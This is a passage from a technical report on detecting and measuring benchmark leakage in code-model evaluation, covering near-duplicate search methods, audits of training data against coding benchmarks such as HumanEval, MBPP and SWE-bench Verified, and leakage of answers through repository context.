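| Allamanis, based on SourcererCC | whole files | single names and literals | 0.8 for distinct tokens, 0.7 with repeats | exact similarity for all pairs |
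| The Stack v1.0 | whole files | 1 word | 0.85 | Jaccard similarity |
| The Stack v2 | whole files | 5 words | 0.7 | none |
| The Stack v3 | whole files | 5 words | 0.7 | Jaccard similarity |
| The Heap | files without comments or spacing | 7 characters | 0.7 | none described |
| Zhou and colleagues | benchmark items against training files | 2 words | 0.7 | Jaccard similarity, then people |

The thresholds are not comparable across rows. In the `average` example, the same edit gave a similarity of 0.82 with single words and zero with five-word runs, so a five-word threshold of 0.7 can be stricter than a one-word threshold of 0.85.

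The settings for The Stack also changed within its first version. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* mentions a stronger method in version 1.2, and Mou lists five-word shingles and a threshold of 0.7 for the dataset, presumably for that release. According to Chopra, BigCode first made this change for its model SantaCoder, where it removed a further 16–20% of files after the original settings had removed 38.6%. Anyone relying on a "near-deduplicated" dataset therefore needs to know which release it is.

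Several of these searches skip short files, as Allamanis's does. BigCode discarded files with fewer than ten words from the first version of The Stack. For the third version, Hugging Face did not index files with fewer than five tokens, so these files have no duplicate label even if copies of them exist.

Katzy and colleagues come closest to what a benchmark builder needs. They weighted their search 60 to 40 in favour of recall, accepting more false matches. They chose seven-character shingles because shorter ones are so common in code that they would inflate the similarity of unrelated files.

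Several earlier projects checked candidate pairs after the initial search. *Granite Code Models* (2024), on a family of models from IBM, describes measuring the similarity of every pair in a bucket before marking duplicates. Lee and colleagues went further, requiring a Jaccard similarity and an edit similarity above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues had two people label each flagged pair and a third settle disagreements. These reviewers rejected most of the pairs. A broad search followed by human checks is sensible for a small test set. The checks improve only precision, though, so the search may still miss a copy with many renamed variables that a person would have recognised.

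### How grouping chains unlike files together

After finding similar pairs, most pipelines put all files linked by any chain of these pairs into one group, called a connected component. But two files that each have high Jaccard similarity to a third may have low similarity to each other, so a group can contain dissimilar files, just as Mockus's families can contain unrelated repositories.

Suppose a file has eleven versions, each with 100 shingles, and every new version replaces ten of the original shingles with new ones. Neighbouring versions share 90 shingles out of 110, a similarity of 0.82. Versions two steps apart share 80 out of 120, a similarity of 0.67, which is below a threshold of 0.7. The first and last versions share no shingles, but all eleven form one group because each version is linked to the next.

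Lee and colleagues found one group of 250,933 near-duplicate documents in C4, a collection of web pages, and 280 groups with more than 5,000. Chaining may not be the cause, since some websites generate thousands of pages from one template.

If a pipeline keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates, that file may be unlike the test file even when a deleted one was a close copy. Chopra ran BigCode's script on whole project histories, where it kept whichever version came first in the input. When he sorted the versions by hash, the script kept the current version of only 52% of files in typical repositories and 40% in mature ones. A benchmark builder should therefore compare test files with the files the model trained on, not just check whether they belong to the same group.

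The first version of The Stack used a less strict rule, under which every file in a group had to be similar to at least one of the files kept. In the example, keeping versions 2, 5, 8 and 11 would satisfy this rule. *UltraData-Code* describes keeping half of each group, rounded up, so its training set deliberately retains near-copies.

A leakage check doesn't need groups, because it only determines whether a given test file has a close match in the training data. Groups are useful when a researcher divides one collection into training and test sets. Assigning each group entirely to one set keeps every detected pair together, and the only harm from chaining is then that a huge group may end up in the test set.

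### Functions copied into longer files

More seriously, whole-file comparison can miss a copied function. Suppose a benchmark's hidden answer is a function with 40 distinct shingles, and someone has pasted it into a training file that has 400 in total. The Jaccard similarity between the function and that file is only 40/400, or 0.1, even though the file contains the whole function. If the test file also has 400 shingles and shares only those 40 with the training file, the similarity between the two files is 40/760, or about 0.05.

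Containment measures what matters here. It is the share of one set's items that also occur in the other:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

For the copied function, containment is 40/40, or 1.0. Jaccard similarity cannot exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger one's, so a search with a threshold of 0.7 excludes every pair in which the smaller set is less than 70% the size of the larger. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would not help, because unrelated files can easily be that similar, and even 50 bands of 5 rows would find only 0.05% of pairs at that similarity.

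In principle, a builder could calculate containment from the MinHash estimate and the two sizes. But with 256 numbers, a similarity of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.019, and converting it to containment in this example multiplies that error about ninefold, to 0.17. This is too uncertain to be useful, and the error grows as the training file gets longer.

This affects the results of Zhou and colleagues, who compared benchmark items with whole training files. Many of their benchmarks consist of short functions, and a solution pasted into a long file of exercises would fall far below their threshold. Their leakage rates are therefore lower bounds, even though people checked every match. The Heap's duplicate labels can also miss such copies.

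An alternative is to divide both collections into functions and compare those. Sajnani and colleagues designed SourcererCC for such blocks of code. It divides the number of tokens two blocks share by the size of the larger block. It would therefore also give a low score to a function and a much longer file that contains a copy of it, but it avoids this problem when it compares two functions.

SourcererCC also avoids the random misses of LSH. It sorts the tokens in each block from rarest to most common and indexes only the first few. For example, if two blocks of five tokens share at least four, at least one shared token must be among the first two in both blocks. SourcererCC can skip every pair that fails this test without losing a match. On an ordinary computer with 12 GB of memory, it searched 250 million lines in four and a half days.

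Small edits can greatly reduce the Jaccard similarity between short functions. In a function with 40 five-word shingles, one isolated edit reduces the similarity to 35/45, or 0.78, and a second reduces it to 30/50, or 0.60. A search with a threshold of 0.7 can therefore miss a copy with only two changed words. The containment after two edits is still 30/40, or 0.75. For a small test set, a builder can compute containment directly by storing the shingles of every hidden passage in a table, reading each training file once and counting the matches.

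Comparing small pieces also produces more accidental matches. Thousands of Java classes contain a three-line method that returns a field's value, so a match on one of these methods is weak evidence of leakage. Setting a minimum length reduces these matches, but the search then misses any duplicates shorter than the minimum.

### Matching runs of words

A simpler method looks for any run of at least n words that occurs in both the test and training data. A program stores every run of n words from the test set, then checks each run of n words in the training data against them. The lengths of the two files don't matter, so this method can find the function that whole-file comparison misses.

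The 20-word rule that Yang and colleagues used for ExecRepoBench is a test of this kind, and they applied it to both CrossCodeEval and The Stack v2. Twenty words is long for code. The whole `average` function has only 14, so the rule could never match it on its own. The hidden passages in ExecRepoBench are often even shorter, averaging 13 tokens for expressions and 9 for statements. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they compared only the hidden passage or also the surrounding code. If they compared only the passage, the rule could not have flagged most of these tasks.

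The rule can also miss copies with renamed variables. It can match millions of unrelated files just because they contain the same licence notice, so the builder should strip comments first.

Other developers chose different run lengths. Lee and colleagues mention eight-word runs in an analysis of GPT-2's data and 13-word runs in the filter for GPT-3, which flagged up to 90% of tasks as potentially contaminated. The benchmark for 1C:Enterprise code described earlier had the same problem with a 13-word rule. Searching for shorter runs finds more altered copies but also more text that matches by coincidence.

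A test that requires most of a passage to match, instead of one unbroken run, allows for some edits. Chopra used such a test to trace bug fixes from SWE-bench through later versions of the same files. A version counted as containing a fix if at least 90% of the fix's added lines appeared in it word for word, ignoring lines with fewer than 12 non-space characters. This amounts to measuring containment with lines instead of shingles.

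The median fix survived in 18 later versions of the files it changed. Chopra estimates that 23% of these versions were less than 80% similar to the file just after the fix, so a whole-file search could miss many of them. The test is less reliable for short fixes. When a fix had at most two usable lines, they were already in the repository beforehand in 9.1% of cases, compared with 2.8% for longer fixes. A hidden passage in a completion benchmark is often just as short, so the builder should compare some of the surrounding code too.

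### Finding repeated passages with suffix arrays

A suffix array finds repeated passages of any length, whereas a word-run test needs a length fixed in advance. To build the array, a program joins all documents into one text and lists every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts endings that start with the same text next to each other, as with "ana" and "anana" here. The program can therefore find repeats by going through the list once and measuring how many opening characters each entry shares with the next.

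Lee and colleagues used this method to find passages of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once. They chose 50 after observing that repeats of fewer than ten tokens were very common. They inspected 25-token matches by hand, found no false positives, and doubled that length to be safe.

Suffix arrays and MinHash find different duplicates. In C4, 77% of the training documents that Lee and colleagues removed with MinHash also had a 50-token match of the kind a suffix array finds. The other 23% did not, for example because two pages came from one template with different place names throughout. Chopra cites earlier work on web text in which searching for repeated passages after MinHash removed 18% of what remained.

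*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a multilingual training set deduplicated with SimHash and suffix arrays. SimHash gives similar texts hashes that differ in only a few bits, but it wrongly matched long documents because these tend to contain the same words. For documents over 6,000 characters, the paper instead uses suffix arrays to find shared passages, and it reports that about 22% of the data was duplicated.

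The 50-token minimum comes from ordinary prose and may not suit code. Import lists, licence notices and standard set-up code can easily be longer, so the search would flag files that merely follow a convention. It would also miss most single-line completions, which are shorter than 50 tokens. Mou thinks it is unclear whether repeated passages should be removed from code collections at all. Cutting a passage out of a program would often break it, so a leakage filter should flag the file or drop the task instead.

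Suffix arrays are also large, at about eight bytes per token. The one for C4 took 1.5 TB, and one for the 4.9 trillion tokens in the training subset of The Stack v3 would need about 39 TB. As with LSH, the builder can instead index the test set and read through the training data.

### Syntax trees and embeddings

A syntax tree represents a program's structure, such as a loop that contains an assignment. A tool that ignores names and compares only the shape of the trees can find copies with every variable renamed, which five-word shingles and 20-word runs both miss. It can also find a function inside a longer file by comparing individual branches. *SWHForest* (2026) presents a structural search layer for very large code collections.

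But different functions often have the same shape. Methods that return a field look alike whatever the field, and so do many functions that check an input and call a library. A structural filter would wrongly reject these. It would still miss a copy in which someone had replaced the call to `sum` with a loop.

Parsing is another obstacle. Allamanis's tool used a parser just to extract names, yet it could process only 112,000 of the roughly 150,000 files in JavaScript-150k because the parser failed on the rest. Hidden passages are even harder to parse, because a fragment cut from the middle of a statement may not have a valid syntax tree of its own.

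Embedding methods use a model to convert each piece of code into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. They are the only approach described here that might recognise a function rewritten in entirely different words. Chopra notes that they could group versions that MinHash separates, but that researchers have applied them to web text and not to code histories. Since each list usually represents a whole document, these methods can also miss a copied function in a long file.

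Zhou and colleagues decided against using learned clone detectors. Many need training examples that resemble the code under study, and researchers had mostly tested them on Java. Some of the benchmarks also contained bug reports and other text, which these detectors cannot compare.

The bigger problem with embeddings is choosing how similar two functions must be before one is removed. A function that reads a spreadsheet and one that writes it use similar words for similar purposes, but knowing one does not reveal the other's code. A strict filter would also reject almost any function that programmers commonly need, because somebody has already written an equivalent. Until there is better evidence on how well embeddings work for code, they are more useful for selecting pairs for people to inspect than for deleting test files automatically.

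## What audits of leakage have found

A leakage audit searches a model's training data for benchmark items. Audits of open training data have found that most benchmarks leak little and a few leak heavily. It is harder to tell how much the leaked items raise a model's score, because code that appears in training data is often also easy or common.

### 83 benchmarks against StarCoder's training data

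The broadest audit is LessLeak-Bench, by Zhou and colleagues, which covers 83 benchmarks for tasks such as writing functions, repairing bugs and finding security flaws. Its automatic search made the 1.7 trillion comparisons mentioned earlier, checking 46,000 Python items against 12 million training files, 42,000 Java items against 20 million, and 21,000 C and C++ items against 14 million. The search flagged some 6,700 pairs, and the human reviewers confirmed only about 28% of them as copies.

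Most of the false matches came from three benchmarks. SWE-bench had 2,175 flagged pairs, of which 221 were real, and two collections of Java code reviews had 1,787, none real. In the other 80 benchmarks, the reviewers confirmed 63% of the flagged pairs. A benchmark builder therefore can't assume that the 28% rate will hold for other kinds of text.

On average, 4.8% of a Python benchmark had leaked, 2.8% of a Java benchmark and 0.7% of a C or C++ benchmark. In 45 of the 83, the audit found no leaked items at all. These are some of the others:

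| Benchmark | Task | Items | Leaked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | repairing classic algorithms | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | recognising clones | 912 | 508 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | repairing bugs | 501 | 55 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported bugs | 500 | 53 | 10.6% |
| HumanEval | writing functions | 164 | 3 | 1.8% |
| APPS | solving programming problems | 10,000 | 108 | 1.1% |
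| MBPP | writing short functions | 974 | 4 | 0.4% |

(The paper gives 10.8% for APPS, which does not match its own counts.)

The averages give every benchmark the same weight, so a single benchmark with high leakage can dominate them. Removing QuixBugs, which has only 40 items, lowers the Python average from 4.8% to about 2%, and removing BigCloneBench lowers the Java average from 2.8% to 0.7%. Zhou and colleagues also warn that bug-repair benchmarks leak 12.5% on average, but QuixBugs accounts for most of that, and the other eight average 1.5%.

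None of the 83 benchmarks is labelled as a completion benchmark. The closest is probably LogBench, where a model writes logging statements for Java code. The leakage rates for its two versions were 3.7% and 2.4%. One repository, apparently a research project on clones in logging code, supplied 229 matching pairs, so it is probably the source of almost all of LogBench's leaks. These figures are a poor basis for estimating leakage in completion benchmarks, which take their tasks directly from the kind of repository that training sets collect.

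The rates also probably understate leakage in current models. Whole-file comparison misses functions pasted into longer files, and StarCoder's data ends in 2022. Training data collected since then could include the benchmarks, along with solutions and discussions people have posted about them.

### How the items got into the training data

Zhou and colleagues traced the leaks in the ten worst-affected benchmarks to four causes. The simplest is that the training data contains the benchmark itself. For example, somebody had uploaded a copy of QuixBugs to GitHub, and StarCoder's developers included it in their training data.

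BugsInPy leaked because it drew on the same repositories as StarCoder's training data, which included six of the benchmark's 17 source projects. BigCloneBench probably leaked the same way, since 504 of its 508 leaked items matched a single repository, a copy of the search engine Elasticsearch. Zhou and colleagues could not confirm this because the download link for the benchmark's source collection had expired.

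APPS and parts of CodeEditorBench leaked through programming websites such as LeetCode, where people practise for job interviews and post their solutions on GitHub. The audit found matches for APPS in 36 repositories with "leetcode" in their names. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub issues, which are public bug reports and requests, and StarCoder's training data also included GitHub issues.

Zhou and colleagues advise model developers to drop repositories whose names contain the name of a benchmark or a word such as "leetcode". This would have removed the copy of QuixBugs. But the name of the repository behind BigCloneBench's leaks, `cragkhit/elasticsearch`, has no apparent connection to the benchmark. Completion benchmarks are most exposed to this kind of overlap, so filtering by benchmark name would do little to protect them.

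### Why two audits of the same benchmarks disagree

An earlier audit, *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024), searched the Python part of The Stack for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. StarCoder's developers had already filtered the data for both benchmarks, but the audit still found 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions and 20.8% of MBPP's, far more than the 1.8% and 0.4% in LessLeak-Bench.

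Riddell and colleagues searched for each solution by moving a window of the same length through every training file, one character at a time, and measuring its edit similarity to the solution at each position. This let them find a function anywhere in a file. They then passed the 500 best matches for each solution to Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares syntax trees and ignores names. They counted a solution as seen if either method gave a perfect score.

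Edit similarity and Dolos compensate for each other's weaknesses. One training file contained a commented-out MBPP solution. Its edit similarity was 91 out of 100, but Dolos gave it a score of 0 because a commented-out function has no syntax tree. In another case, the structure was the same but the names differed, and Dolos gave the higher score.

However, Dolos also produces false matches. One MBPP task asks for a function that counts the positive numbers in a list. Dolos gave a perfect score to an unrelated function that counts values less than or equal to zero, because the two have the same structure. Riddell and colleagues acknowledge such errors but do not say how common they are. The true rate is therefore probably between the two audits' figures of 0.4% and 20.8%. This wide gap is a good reason to check an audit's search method before relying on its result.

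### Leaks through synthetic data and model selection

A search of the original training files can miss leaks that reach a model indirectly. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) describe two such routes in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*. They also found that direct copying was widespread. A keyword search on GitHub returned at least 43 hits for every HumanEval task, with a median of 99.

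The first indirect route is synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another model. If that model has memorised a benchmark, it may write close variants of the tasks. Matton and colleagues at Cohere added evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset, to the data used to fine-tune one of the company's models. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on a new benchmark they had written did not change. They found many HumanEval tasks reworded in evol-instruct, but could not tell whether these came from leakage or whether a large synthetic dataset simply covers most short programming exercises.

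The other route to leakage is model selection. A developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best HumanEval score has fitted the model to HumanEval, even if no version trained on any of its tasks. Comparing files cannot detect this. The same problem arises with any completion benchmark that developers use to choose between versions.

The new benchmark, LBPP, has 161 Python problems. Annotators wrote them from scratch or with inspiration from textbooks that were not freely available online, and kept only problems that a strong model had failed to solve. Some models ranked differently on LBPP, such as Mistral Large, which was first of 28 models on HumanEval and fifth on LBPP. Matton and colleagues suggest that such changes may reveal overfitting to the older benchmarks. But LBPP is also much harder, so two models can swap ranks because one is better at hard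 problems. Matton and colleagues knew that LBPP would also leak once published, so it is not safe evidence about models trained since its release.

### How much leaked items move a score

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of leakage on APPS scores. StarCoder-7B's pass@1 was 4.9 times as high on the leaked test problems (4.4%) as on the rest (0.9%).

The paper does not report how many leaked problems this comparison used, but its figures suggest a very small number. The three versions of StarCoder each have three scores on the leaked problems, and all nine are consistent with 45 problems attempted three times each. If that is right, StarCoder-7B solved six of the 45, each in one attempt out of three, and the two smaller models solved five each. If the leaked problems had been like the others, we would expect StarCoder-7B to solve about one. Six is too many to attribute to chance, but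 the ratio of 4.9 is imprecise, since one more or one fewer solved problem would change it by about 0.8.

The effect on the whole benchmark is a different matter. If s is the share of leaked items and g is the gap between a model's scores on leaked and clean items, then the leaked items raise its overall score by

overall score − score on clean items = s × g.

On APPS, 45 of the 5,000 problems leaked, so the leaked share s is 0.9%. StarCoder-7B's score gap g between leaked and other problems is 3.5 points, so the leak adds about 0.03 points to its overall score. In the audit by Riddell and colleagues, StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems they counted as seen and 33.8% of the others. Here s is 20.8% and g is 37.4 points, which adds 7.8 points to the overall score. A large gap barely changes the overall score if few problems leaked, so an audit needs to report both s and g.

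### Are leaked items simply easier?

A model may do better on leaked items because it has trained on the answers, or because the items are easier. The second explanation is quite plausible for APPS. People post solutions to the problems they solved, so easy problems probably have more solutions on GitHub. APPS sorts its problems into three difficulty levels, but Zhou and colleagues do not compare the levels of leaked and clean problems.

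HumanEval shows that a gap in scores between problems found in the training data and the rest can be misleading. Riddell and colleagues found solutions to 20 of its problems in The Pile, and CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on The Pile, solved 60% of those 20 problems but only 8.3% of the rest. The Pile dates from 2020 and HumanEval from 2021, so the matches cannot be copies of the benchmark. They must be functions that programmers had already written for other purposes, or functions that merely look similar. Such functions are likely to be simple and common, and a model would do well on them even without training on those particular files.

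To separate the two explanations, we need to know how well a model that has not trained on the same items solves them. Riddell and colleagues had such a model for MBPP. It was trained on The Pile, which contained only two of the 104 solutions they found in The Stack.

| Model | Trained on | 104 problems found in The Stack | Other 396 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | The Stack | 71.2% | 33.8% |
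| CodeGen-NL-16B | The Pile | 11.5% | 21.7% |

(The last figure follows from CodeGen's overall score of 19.6%.)

CodeGen did worse on the 104 problems than on the others, so they were not easier for it. One way to estimate the effect of exposure is to subtract the unexposed model's gap from the exposed model's gap:

effect = (E_seen − E_unseen) − (U_seen − U_unseen),

where E is the exposed model, U is the unexposed one, and "seen" refers to the items in E's training data. Here that gives 37.4 − (−10.2), or 47.6 points. The number is rough, because CodeGen is much weaker overall and a problem can be hard for one model and easy for another. But it is strong evidence that easy problems do not explain StarCoderBase's advantage on MBPP. The same check fails for HumanEval, where 16 of the 31 solutions found in The Stack were also in The Pile.

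A model can fail a problem even after training on code similar to the solution. StarCoderBase failed some problems whose solutions had ten or more close matches in its training data. One problem was to find "the closest smaller number than n", and the reference solution just returns n − 1. The model had certainly trained on code like that, but nothing in the training data connected such code with this odd description.

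Riddell and colleagues report that removing problems with similar training code narrowed the gap between StarCoderBase and Pythia-12B on MBPP from 23.8 points to 13.9. They suggest that leakage may explain much of the difference between models. However, they removed different problems for each model, depending on its training data, which weakens the comparison because the two final scores are for different tests. Removing every problem with similar code in either training set would make the comparison fair.

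### Exposure to only part of a task

The most reliable design is to train the same model twice, once with the test items in its training data and once without. Any difference in score on those items then comes from exposure, however easy they are. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, did this with two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In one training set, they replaced random examples with the same number of test items, so both sets were the same size.

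They also distinguished between kinds of exposure. A coding task has an input, such as a description, and an output, such as a function. The training data may contain only the input, only the output, both in unrelated places, or both together. They tested each case on three tasks: translating code between languages, writing code from a description, and describing code.

Training large models twice would have been too expensive, so the audit used a different control for LLaMA-33B and StarCoder. For each task, it compared the models' scores on 100 items from their training data with their scores on altered versions of the same items. Parts of the names were changed, for example `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`, but the logic stayed the same.

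| What the training data contained | Change in the large models' scores, relative to the altered version |
|---|---|
| the input only | −4.0% to +3.4% |
| the output only | −9.2% to +1.3% |
| both, in separate places | −7.6% to +4.7% |
| both, together | +5.6% to +21.8% |

Only the last kind of exposure raised scores consistently. For example, when writing Java functions, StarCoder scored 27.9 out of 100 for text matching on the original items and 25.4 on the altered ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that exposure does not always inflate scores, and that benchmark builders can worry less about tasks whose inputs and outputs rarely occur together, such as translation.

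Completion is not one of those tasks because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the code before a gap normally comes directly before the answer in the training data too. A model trained on a copy of the test file has learned the answer as the continuation of the exact prompt it will receive. Yang and colleagues' results therefore support strict filtering for completion benchmarks, even though they did not test completion.

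The distinction between paired and output-only exposure could still help a builder judge partial copies, such as a function pasted from a test file into another project. If the gap is in the middle of the function, the copy includes the answer and the lines leading up to it, so the exposure is paired. If the gap covers the whole function, the copy contains the answer but not the code before it in the test file. This is closer to output-only exposure, although the function's first line may be enough for a model to reproduce the rest.

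The large-model results could misstate the effect of exposure in either direction. The altered items are near-duplicates of text the models trained on, so a model may recall them too, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Unnatural new names might also make the altered items harder to predict, which would make the effect look larger. The same kind of renaming did not consistently lower scores in the other rows of the table, so this second bias seems less likely.

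Each experiment ran five times on the same 100 items, which measures random variation in the model's output but not how much the result depends on the choice of items. The paper also describes a two-sided test, but its figures fit a one-sided test for higher scores on the original items. In one translation task, LLaMA scored 24.8 on the original items and 26.5 on the altered ones, with almost no variation between runs. The paper gives a p-value of 1.000, but a two-sided test would have found a significant difference. The results are therefore evidence that partial exposure did not raise scores, but they don't show that the two versions were equally hard.

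Exposure to inputs and outputs together in the training data did not significantly raise either small model's score after fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples of the task. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning, however, it scored 34.8 for translating Java to C# with exposure and 21.0 without it. In a further experiment with only 500 fine-tuning examples, the advantage was visible at first but faded as training continued. Fine-tuning can apparently overwrite what a small model has memorised. GPT-2 had 150 million parameters here, so the result is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

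### Checking a filtered training set

Model developers can also test whether their own filters worked. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, built a dataset called Clean-PR from two million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. They used it to train the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B further, then tested the result on SWE-bench. To keep the test problems out, they combined several filters:

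- They excluded every repository in the SWE-bench test sets.
- They hashed all source files and flagged any that matched any version of a file in the test set, which catches unchanged copies in other repositories.
- They removed examples that shared a run of 15 tokens with a reference fix, which catches fragments of copied code.
- They removed examples whose text had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with a test problem's description.

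Each filter catches leakage that the previous one misses, but a fix with renamed variables could still pass all of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore used an embedding model to find the most similar training example for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They sorted the problems into five groups of 100 by this similarity and compared the groups' success rates.

| Similarity to the closest training example | Problems solved |
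|---|---|
| highest | 25% |
| second highest | 33% |
| middle | 34% |
| second lowest | 30% |
| lowest | 31% |

The model did worst on the most similar problems, though it should have done best on them if leaked fixes had driven the results. The correlation between similarity and success was −0.061, not significantly different from zero. Zhu and colleagues also read the ten most similar pairs and found common programming patterns but no leaked solutions.

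This is good evidence against widespread leakage from the new data, but it could not rule out a few leaked problems. If ten of the 100 most similar problems had leaked and the model had solved all ten, the group's success rate would have risen by only seven or eight points, which is within the normal variation for a group of that size. The most similar problems may also be harder for an unrelated reason, which would hide any advantage the model gained from leakage. Reading the closest pairs is therefore an important part of the check.

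The check covers only the Python pull requests. Qwen2.5-Coder had already trained on a large amount of public code, which may include the test repositories, and only its developer can search that data. As with CoCoMIC, this affects the absolute score (30.6%) more than the comparison with the same base model trained without Clean-PR (17.6%).

### What a model's behaviour reveals

Without the training data, an auditor can only look for signs of exposure in what a model writes or in the probabilities it assigns. Methods that try to decide in this way whether a text was in the training data are called membership inference. Many rely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

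perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 10 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text from the training data should have a lower perplexity than new text.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether low perplexity identifies leaked items, using 1,300 human-labelled benchmark items, half of which had leaked. They ranked the items by perplexity under three versions of StarCoder and checked how many of the lowest-ranked items had leaked. The share was usually between 40% and 50%. Picking items at random would have given 50%, so perplexity did not help identify leaked items in this test.

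One reason is that boilerplate is predictable, and so has low perplexity, whether or not the model has trained on that copy. The test was also unusually hard. The items labelled as not leaked came from pairs that the automatic search had flagged and people had rejected, so they resembled the training data. Perplexity might do better at separating leaked files from ordinary unseen code, but benchmark builders most need help with the borderline cases.

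More elaborate methods also perform poorly. Without access to the model's internal states, BUZZER recognised training code only about 60% of the time. Riddell and colleagues note that methods based on output probabilities work mainly for text with several copies in the training data and are unreliable for text that appears once. Many files in a completion benchmark will appear there only once.

Evidence of leakage is clearer when a model reproduces the reference answer. Matton and colleagues gave a commercial model parts of HumanEval tasks, cut so that the instructions were ambiguous. The model still wrote the exact reference solution, which would be an unlikely guess. The builder of a completion benchmark can run a similar test by hiding a line with an arbitrary detail, such as an unusual constant or the wording of an error message, and checking whether the model supplies it from a prompt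 that does not determine it. Matches on several such details are hard to explain without exposure. Failure to match does not rule out exposure, because a model can benefit from training on a file without being able to recite it.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Evidence of this kind helped lead OpenAI to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, which it had helped create in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced the decision in February. The benchmark's tasks all come from public Python projects, and the fixes are public too.

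OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models sometimes reproduced a reference fix or details of a task description word for word. Gemini wrote out the description and the exact change when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model recalled, so the experiment shows that exposure occurred but not how much it raised the scores.

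The benchmark's tests made the problem worse. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that was not given in the task description, and others checked for features missing from the description. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

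About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. If a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark failed all of them, it could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was 80.9%. Near the 84% limit, a higher score may show only that a model remembers more of the benchmark. Exact-match scoring can create a similar limit in a completion benchmark because it rewards memorised variable names.

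OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning revealed less leakage there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI reports scores on the benchmark's public part, whose tasks can enter training data in the same way.

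## Answers that leak from the test repository itself

The third condition for a held-out test is that the prompt does not contain the answer. Repository-level prompts include passages from the project's other files, so a model can get the answer from those passages even if it has never trained on the repository.

### Code written after the answer

Most benchmark builders take a finished project, hide a passage and let a retrieval program search everything else. Some of the remaining code exists only because the hidden passage does. If the passage is a function, other files may call it and tests may check its results, but the developer usually wrote the function before any of this code existed. Future context leakage occurs when the prompt includes code that did not exist when the developer wrote the answer.

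*SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025) describes a file that defines a function called `save` and a second file that imports it. The second file prints that it is saving to disk, calls `save(y)` and prints "saved". Deleting the definition leaves the second file unchanged. If the builder also deletes the import and the call, the printed messages still show what the missing function did, and its name is still in the first file's list of public functions.

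Later code can also help a model even if it doesn't mention the hidden function. *HumanEvo* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a task based on a Django function from January 2019. The retrieval program supplied a similar function from September 2022, and the model completed the task correctly. Using the latest version of a project can also make a task harder. In another example, the hidden function dated from January 2015, and the developers had since deleted very similar code from the repository. The retrieval program found nothing useful, and the model failed.

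In fill-in-the-middle tasks, the leak may be in the same file. In the `average` example, the line after the gap is `return round(mean, 2)`. A programmer repairing a finished function would already have that line, but one typing from top to bottom would not have written it yet.

These problems remain common. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) notes that researchers still generally test repository-level systems on a single snapshot of each project.

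### Rolling the repository back

HumanEvo excludes the target function and any later code by restoring each repository to the last commit before the function was added. Zheng and colleagues collected more than 10,000 pull requests from popular projects and kept 400 that added both a function and tests for it, half in Python and half in Java. They gave the model the function's declaration, a description and passages from the restored repository, then ran the project's own tests on the code it wrote.

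They then repeated the experiment with the latest version of each project as the source of the passages. All seven models did better with the latest version. These are the results for three of them, as shares of tasks solved:

| Model | Python, latest version | Python, rolled back | Java, latest version | Java, rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 29.0% | 22.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 31.0% | 25.0% | 15.5% | 11.5% |
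| GPT-4 | 34.5% | 26.5% | 20.5% | 14.5% |

Rolling back the repository lowered scores for every model and method of choosing passages, by between 10.0% and 61.1% in relative terms. The largest drop was from 18.0% to 7.0%, so using the latest version had more than doubled that score.

Functions that used code from outside their own class lost 30.9% on average, compared with 14.0% for those that used only their own class. This is a problem for repository-level completion benchmarks, which often select tasks that need code from other files. The inflation also generally grew as Zheng and colleagues took the passages from later versions, so old functions in long-lived projects are most at risk.

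Some tasks changed in the opposite direction from the totals. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 20 Java tasks only with the latest version and 10 only with the rolled-back one. Zheng and colleagues attribute cases like these 10 to useful code that developers later deleted. Chance probably explains some of them, because the models' output varied from run to run.

Rolling back does not help meet the first condition. The models may have trained on these projects, since the tasks predate 2023. As with CoCoMIC, any such training affects the absolute scores more than the comparison.

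### Removing the function and its traces

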